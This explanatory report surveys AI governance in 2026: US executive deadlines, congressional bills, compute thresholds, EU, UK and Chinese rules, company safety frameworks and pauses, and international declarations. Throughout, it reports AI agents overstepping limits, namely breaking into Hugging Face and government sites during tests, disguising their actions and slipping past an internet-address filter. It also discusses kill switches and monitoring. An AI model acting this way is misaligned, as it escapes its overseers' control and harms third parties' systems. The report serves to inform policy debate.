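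In October, after meeting the companies' leaders, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Force soon told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

On 3 December members of the Force met the companies and settled on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported the deadlines, which the White House had announced. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for stopping models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee review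 their compliance by then too.

These deadlines are more specific than anything in the extinction statement. However, the companies choose their own auditors, and the announcement mentions no penalty for missing a deadline. The government's export controls may still make the promises harder to break than they appear.

Trump could sign the Accord without changing his mind about extinction. The summer's break-ins probably shaped its contents, since the promised controls respond to them. Several of the companies' leaders had publicly asked for a slower pace or more oversight, which made it awkward to do nothing. An agreement without legislation also suited a president who opposes regulation, and it came five weeks before an election. How much each of these mattered to Trump is a guess.

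### Four proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed much stronger measures. Three of the four main proposals would put a regulator in the Commerce Department. The fourth, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would create a new department and ban superintelligence permanently.

| Proposal | What triggers it | Regulator | Power to block a model | Status in early December 2026 |
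|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developing frontier models, with duties that grow with the developer's size | A new office in the Commerce Department, using licensed independent assessors | Yes; in the July version, for an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced in July; Lori Trahan has revised it without her Republican co-author |
| MONITOR Act | Releasing an advanced model | A new Commerce Department regulator, using independent assessors | Yes, since every release needs approval | Adam Schiff announced it on 3 December |
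| SAFE AI Act | Using an advanced model inside the company or releasing it | The Commerce Department, with government evaluators inside companies | Yes, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Training with at least 10²⁵ operations, or building superintelligence | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Yes, with a pause first and approval before deployment afterwards | Introduced in both chambers in September; in committee |

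Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three Commerce Department bills. It would let the testing centre make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep people overseeing AI research, which could amount to a ban on fully automating that research. No earlier bill had dealt directly with the pace of AI development. The Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other rules would start only after 18 months, too late for the swarm of agents that Amodei fears within a year.

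The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is a smaller measure, but it is the bill most clearly linked to one of these calls. Rep. Whitesides's office states that it "responds directly to Pacing the Frontier", the July letter from AI company staff. The bill, a modest step like the letter, would have the federal testing centre track how well AI systems do AI research.

The ban proposed by Sanders and Casar also owes much to the people raising the alarm. Sanders argued that if AI leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them continue, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. The bill resembles the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement but is stricter, because the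 institute named conditions for lifting its proposed prohibition. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on these risks, declined to endorse the ban and asked for a more measured approach.

Trahan wrote that Mythos's hacking abilities had moved her to support the Great American AI Act, the 269-page draft that she and the Republican Jay Obernolte released on 4 June, according to LawAI. The draft's safety rules became the FRONTIER Act in July. That bill's text is timestamped the morning of 22 July, the day after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The attack drew attention to the bill but happened too late to have prompted it.

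Two other sponsors, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, did react to the attack, introducing the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require the largest developers to be able to shut their systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and defying an emergency order would carry a penalty of up to $20 million a day. But the bill would not have covered the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it excludes incidents during "structured testing" and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI's agents were taking a test and used an unreleased model.

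Schiff bases his case for the MONITOR Act on the race between companies. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reported that in October he called the race a "collective action problem" and said self-policing was not enough. Many of the people calling for a slowdown make the same argument, though legislators also make it about other industries.

### The fight over state laws

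Lobbying most visibly affected the debate over whether a federal law should override state laws. The June draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. The software and technology trade associations backed the draft, Hendrix reports, while consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, attacked the override. One group paid for advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose "a ban on state AI legislation", according to Roll Call (2026).

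The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, still prevented states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports. Rep. Obernolte's office defended this as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. On 19 November Trahan published a new outline that would override only weaker state laws, and Obernolte has not signed on to it. The advertisements may have helped bring about the new outline, but so may the election that Trahan's party had won two weeks earlier. According to Hashim and colleagues, MONITOR and SAFE would also leave stronger state laws in place.

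Senate negotiators were still taking the opposite approach in September. Their draft would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but also overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators included John Thune, then the Republican majority leader, so interest in a power to block models extended beyond Democrats.

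### A threshold that GPT-4 would exceed

The Sanders–Casar bill would pause work on AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. An H100 chip performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 10,000 of them would reach the threshold in about 29 days. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the threshold. By that estimate, the bill would halt work on models trained with as much computation as GPT-4, which OpenAI released to the public in March 2023.

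The bill would bar companies from training, modifying or fine-tuning covered systems until the new department had its staff and safety rules, according to The Standard. Read literally, this would also stop a company from retraining a model to correct a dangerous fault. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive people. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack disguised what they were doing, so a strict regulator might find that this ban already applied to existing models.

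The threshold would also miss some capable systems. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with less than half that many operations, yet it reasons much better than the original GPT-4. If algorithms improve at the rate Scher and colleagues estimate, the head of the department would have to lower the threshold to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two to keep pace. Each cut would put more universities and small firms over the threshold.

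Biden's order and SB 53 set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations of training compute, five times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. The EU uses 10²⁵, the same figure as Sanders and Casar, but lets developers that cross it continue if they test their models and manage the risks.

### Europe, Britain and China

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and negotiators added most of the rules for general-purpose models later. Weeks after the pause letter, several members of the European Parliament who were working on the Act replied with their own letter. They disagreed with some of the pause letter's more alarmist statements but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to the Parliament. Few leaders have acknowledged a call so openly.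 Still, ChatGPT's popularity had already made it hard to leave general-purpose models out of the law, and France and Germany pressed for lighter rules late in the negotiations.

Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Since August 2025, its developer has had to test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A code of practice lists weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation as the main risks to examine. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and can restrict or withdraw a model, but developers do not need permission to release one.

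The EU has left open whether these duties will always be enough. The Act requires the Commission to review the rules periodically and lets it change the threshold. The attack on Hugging Face gives the Commission a reason to look at the exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market.

Before winning the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models, but it has not passed such a law. The government relies on its AI Security Institute, which depends on the companies' cooperation. Britain therefore has more capacity to test models than the US government does, but less leverage over the companies.

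China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI with the United States. Since August 2023, it has required a form of approval before some generative AI is released. Companies that offer the public generative AI capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The main purpose is political control of what the systems produce, so the rules do not show that Beijing has accepted the warnings about extinction. However, a 2025 Chinese government framework lists loss of control over AI among the dangers.

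### What the public has been asked

Polls show that most Americans want more regulation of AI. They are less clear about whether fear of catastrophe is the reason.

| Who answered | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,001 US voters, July 2023 | Whether "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war | 70% agreed |
| 273 Harvard undergraduates, 2024 | The same statement | About 40% agreed |
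| Americans, early 2026 (Annenberg) | How much the government has done to regulate AI | 65% said too little: 77% of Democrats, 53% of Republicans |
| Americans, 2026 (AP-NORC) | Concern about AI's effects on the environment | 53% extremely or very concerned, up from 41% a year earlier |
| Voters leaving the polls, November 2026 (NBC) | The weight of AI and data centres in their choice of candidate | More than half said they weighed heavily |

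The first two figures come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. People tend to agree with a statement that an interviewer reads to them, and they could agree with this one without saying what they would give up to reduce the risk. Support also varies a great deal by group, with a gap of 30 points between voters and students.

The exit poll combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about a new data centre's use of electricity and water would have given the same answer as one who feared extinction. The rise in environmental concern suggests that voters angry about data centres are common.

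### The midterms of November 2026

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. Many of the winners had promised action on data centres and surveillance. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, write that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to deal with AI. The exit poll makes this plausible, but the president's party nearly always loses House seats in midterm elections, so the size of the victory alone is not evidence of a mandate on AI.

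The election has made several sponsors of AI bills more powerful. House Democrats chose Lieu for their fourth-highest post, and he wants the kill switch bill passed before the old Congress ends in early January. Members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate incidents as they happen. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their committees.

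Democrats cannot pass a strict law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so even if every Democrat voted for the bill, they would need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed it, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, which would require the votes of about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte said in September he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, and that the pieces of his AI package could come together for a floor vote in December. By early December, none of the main AI safety bills had become law.

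The states may move faster than Congress. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and have gained full control of six more state governments. In Congress, much depends on Republicans such as Moran, Lieu's partner on the kill switch bill. Moran argues that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards if it wants to win the presidency in 2028.

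## What have companies and countries agreed to do?

Companies and governments can make promises to one another without new legislation. Since 2023, AI companies have promised to test their models against danger thresholds, to hold back any model they cannot make safe and, most recently, to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Governments have signed declarations at summits, and the United States and China have agreed to warn each other about serious accidents. Almost all of these promises are voluntary, so their value depends on how specific they are, who can check them and what happens to anyone who breaks them.

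### How a safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a company's written plan for handling a model that may have become dangerous. The company first describes a capability that would worry it, such as giving a beginner real help with a known biological weapon. It then tests each new model for that capability, using expert questions, simulated attacks and specialists who try to draw out harmful answers. If the model has the capability, or the company cannot rule it out, the company must put specific safeguards in place before going further. These may be filters that block dangerous requests, or tighter security to prevent theft of the model's weights.

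Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks become "intolerable". They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not mitigate those risks (Hemmadi, 2024, *AI safety institutes form network*).

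The promise is less strict than it sounds, because each company sets its own threshold, chooses the tests and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. A company that raised its threshold a week before a release could still claim to have kept its word. Outsiders could at least see the change, since California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish their frameworks.

Frameworks have also focused on release. Under OpenAI's 2025 version, models rated "High" needed safeguards before release, and only those rated "Critical" also needed them during development. OpenAI first rated a model Critical on 1 September 2026, so the requirement for safeguards during development did not cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test in July. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.

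### The promise to pause

Besides testing its models, Anthropic promised in its original policy to stop training more powerful ones if their capabilities grew faster than it could build the required safeguards, until the safeguards caught up. Anthropic dropped this pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. The company would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies instead on published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk.

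Anthropic justifies its rule with the race argument, which may be sensible for a single company. But if every company followed the same rule, none would pause in a close race, because none would have a significant lead. In an uneven race, only the leader would pause, and only until the others caught up. Companies that follow such a rule need an agreement with their rivals before they can slow down, and Dario Amodei asked for one seven months later.

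The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which, in Hemmadi's summary, has no exception for competition. No one is responsible for deciding whether Anthropic broke that promise.

### What the companies stopped

Within six months of that change, Anthropic and OpenAI were both pausing some of their work. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. This is roughly how a framework should work. The later pauses mostly followed incidents in which agents escaped their restrictions. The details in the table come largely from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and news agency reports.

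| Announced | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations, and training in higher-risk practice environments | Several weeks for the training |
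| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models | Until it is confident in additional safeguards |

The September pause was the widest. According to the Press Trust of India, it began after an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and asked an outside chatbot questions. The Associated Press linked it instead to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. A few days later, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks.

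It is uncertain how much OpenAI stopped in September. Its announcement covered "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, and journalists reported that it had halted training. But if "with tool-use" applies to all three activities, OpenAI could have continued any training that doesn't give a model tools, which would include most pre-training.

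The August pauses are evidence that companies will interrupt profitable work, but the companies sacrificed little by pausing. Two weeks is a small part of the six-month lead over China that Scher and colleagues thought the United States had. Shelving the release probably hurt OpenAI more, since it gave competitors time to sell their own models.

Outsiders can't easily check a pause. A data centre uses electricity whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers, and a company can describe the same run as research or as preparation for release. As of August, neither company had promised to admit permanent outside evaluators, so the public had to rely mostly on the companies' own announcements.

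### Letting evaluators in

Anthropic made that promise on 12 September, and OpenAI soon did the same. An evaluator inside the company could confirm that a training run had stopped, or notice that managers had weakened a threshold so that a model would pass. In October, however, reports appeared that companies had tried to limit how evaluators may use what they learn.

Some limits on what evaluators can disclose are reasonable, because a company's training methods are valuable to rivals and a list of unrepaired security flaws would help attackers. But Amodei cites banking supervisors as a model, and they report to a regulator that can restrict the bank's business. An AI evaluator who is allowed to speak only to the company's managers can catch an honest mistake, but has little power if the managers know about a risk and decide to accept it.

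The investigators of the Hugging Face attack published their conclusions even though OpenAI could remove non-public information. Companies could adopt a similar compromise by letting embedded evaluators publish whether each promise had been kept while withholding the technical details. A company that refused even this would be asking the public to trust an inspection without knowing its result.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

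Governments began with broad declarations and have only recently returned to specific risks. None of the agreements in the table carries a published penalty.

| Agreement | Parties | Main duty | Deadline | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Identify frontier risks and cooperate on research | None | Nobody |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies | Set risk thresholds, and stop if they cannot mitigate the risks | Frameworks due by February 2025 | Mainly the companies |
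| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission | Make AI open, safe and sustainable | None | Nobody |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission | Coordinate standards and explore a UN institution | None | Nobody yet; the institution would enable verification |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | The United States and China | Discuss risks and set up a channel for incident warnings | Next talks in November 2026 | No public arrangement |
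| Paris Call, November 2026 | 9 governments and 9 or 10 companies | Build a common testing framework, disclose risks and be able to shut models down | None | Independent evaluators "where appropriate" |

The countries at Bletchley Park, including the United States and China, agreed to build a shared understanding of frontier risks and stressed the need to test models for safety, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada helps shape global dialogue on the responsible and safe use* (2023). In Seoul six months later, 11 governments agreed that their new AI safety institutes would share research and information.

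The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, was mostly about growth. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a plan to invest €200 billion in AI, and Emmanuel Macron had just announced €109 billion for France, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. A commentary in the Deccan Herald complained that the summit's statement focused on economic opportunities and replaced earlier commitments to testing with vague aims such as "trustworthy" AI.

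China and India signed the Paris text, according to the list published by CNW (2025), but the United States and Britain did not. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, warned that AI would not bring a new industrial revolution if governments stopped its creators from taking risks. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that a spokesperson for the British prime minister said discussions were continuing and Britain would sign only initiatives "in the UK's national interest". Organisers of open letters often soften a text to gain signatures, but the United States, which has the most leading developers, did not sign the Paris text even though it contained hardly any duties.

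Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute saw this as part of a broader turn from safety towards national defence and competition for markets. The British institute still worked on loss of control after the change, later reporting unsanctioned behaviour by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

India hosted the next summit in February 2026. The meetings' titles reflected the change in emphasis, from the "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley Park to the "AI Action Summit" in Paris and the "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi. The break-ins of 2026 then brought attention back to safety. When Macron gathered leaders again that November, they credited the Seoul commitments in their declaration with laying the groundwork and did not mention the Paris or New Delhi summits.

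### Leaders at the United Nations

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a declaration, published in full in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Twenty-two leaders signed it. One of them, von der Leyen, signed for the European Commission, so Stanciuc (2026) counts 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, though news reports often say 22. The other signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

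Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the leaders wanted companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They wanted governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring countries together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

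The last proposal would give governments a threshold that the developer cannot change by itself, which no company framework can do. But the leaders did not specify any thresholds or create the institution. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out that they also did not ask outright for a slowdown. They describe testing as mandatory, but it will be mandatory only where a government passes a law. Most leading developers are in the United States and China, which did not sign. Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign either, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

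On the same day, the UN's scientific panel on AI published its analysis of the Hugging Face attack. The panel concluded that the traditional approach to safety was failing, though it did not predict a severe loss of control. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*, a report from Singapore, the panel recommended that developers copy aviation and nuclear power by using several layers of protection: limits on agents' tools, records of their activity, monitoring, and a way to cut them off. This advice is more practical than anything in the leaders' declaration, and a company could follow it without waiting for a treaty.

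Two days later Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council. The Council is one of the few bodies that can impose obligations on every country, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions. Donald Trump had spoken at the UN the day before against global control of AI, so the briefing was unlikely to lead to binding rules.

### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

Trump was more willing to deal with China directly. After he met Xi Jinping in Washington that week, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The two official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The White House text calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and promises another exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text says "AI Dialogue" and "in November 2026". China's foreign ministry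 said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, suggested that the US and China could discuss AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports this, along with China's view that the UN should have the central role in governing AI. In a speech covered by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent added that he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

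As of early December, it was unclear whether the November round had taken place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as forthcoming on 17 November, and neither government appeared to have announced since then that the talks had happened, though they may have met quietly. The date was the only part of the agreement that outsiders could easily have checked.

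The two countries also need rules about when to use the channel. Specialists interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an alert might follow whenever an AI agent broke into a website in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Waiting for serious harm would give the other government little time to prepare. Reporting every break-in would require each side to reveal more about what its models can do and where its controls are weak, which neither will like while they are competing.

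Triolo also pointed out that a government can share only what it knows, so both countries would first have to make their own companies report incidents. Trump's Super Intelligence Force has begun asking American companies for such reports. Even if it worked, a channel between the United States and China would not warn other countries, such as Australia, which has said that an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government health data portals.

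A hotline helps only if both sides answer it, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, according to VOA. He still thought that talking could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. That is a fair defence of the dialogue, but the dialogue does not limit what either country may build.

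### The Paris Call

On 9 November Macron brought together about fifty leaders, company heads and researchers, some of them by video. They agreed on the text that the French presidency published as Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Early reports disagreed about how many companies had signed it:

- Seven is the figure in Libnanews (2026), which describes companies that took part. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) explains that executives of seven companies attended the meeting, so this is probably a count of participants.
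- Ten companies are in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), along with six governments and four civil society organisations, among them Yoshua Bengio's LawZero.
- Nine companies and nine governments are in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone have joined the list, and the Japanese company Sakana AI is no longer on it.

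The nine companies on both lists are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The call remained open to new signatories, which explains the extra governments but not why Sakana AI no longer appears. The French and Dutch copies include "verification" among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian copy does not. Its inclusion in the version France published matters because outside checks are the hardest part of any such agreement.

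In the strongest commitment, developers promise to build mechanisms that can stop the models under their control, "including during training and internal use". Unlike the AI Kill Switch bill in Congress, this would cover a test like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Developers also promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing refusals from publicly downloadable models, but promise no particular remedy.

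Other passages are easier to evade. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with their "existing practices", so a company that now gives evaluators little access could argue that it need not give them more. Governments will make it clear who is responsible for large-scale damage and protect whistleblowers who raise concerns on reasonable grounds. Together the signatories will publish non-sensitive test results, report serious incidents and consider "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but they set no date for any of this.

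Bessent attended, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta had not signed either, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The call therefore binds OpenAI and Anthropic, at least morally, but not some of the competitors they say would have to slow down with them. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to raise the subject at the G20, which includes the United States and China, when Britain chairs it in 2027.

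Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the declaration's contents, but that such promises fail without regulators to follow them up, "because it hasn't worked before" (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). Anthropic's change of policy after Seoul supports his view. But safety frameworks began as voluntary documents in 2023, and in 2025 California required the largest developers to publish them. Companies find it harder to call a rule impossible once they have publicly said they follow it. The Paris promises could become law in the same way, but only if legislators take them up.

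### Has anyone met the red-lines deadline?

The 2025 Red Lines call asked governments to have international red lines in operation, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. By early December they had not done so. None of the agreements since the call forbids a particular use or behaviour of AI or provides a way to punish violations.

Some older agreements come close to the campaign's proposals, but only in narrow areas. Treaties already prohibit biological and chemical weapons, whether or not AI helps to make them, although the biological treaty has no inspectors. In November 2024, ten months before the campaign began, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This resembles one of the campaign's examples, but they set up no way to check compliance.

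The campaign's organisers had also described easier ways to make progress by the deadline, such as a UN resolution welcoming red lines or a ministerial statement opening negotiations. The nearest equivalent is the September declaration, whose signatories accept that countries should meet when AI passes certain thresholds. But they only ask UN members to explore the idea, and negotiations have not begun. The UN could still pass a resolution welcoming red lines in the last weeks of December. That could not produce the enforcement demanded in the call, because governments would still have to agree on what the red lines are, who inspects the developers and what happens to a country that refuses.
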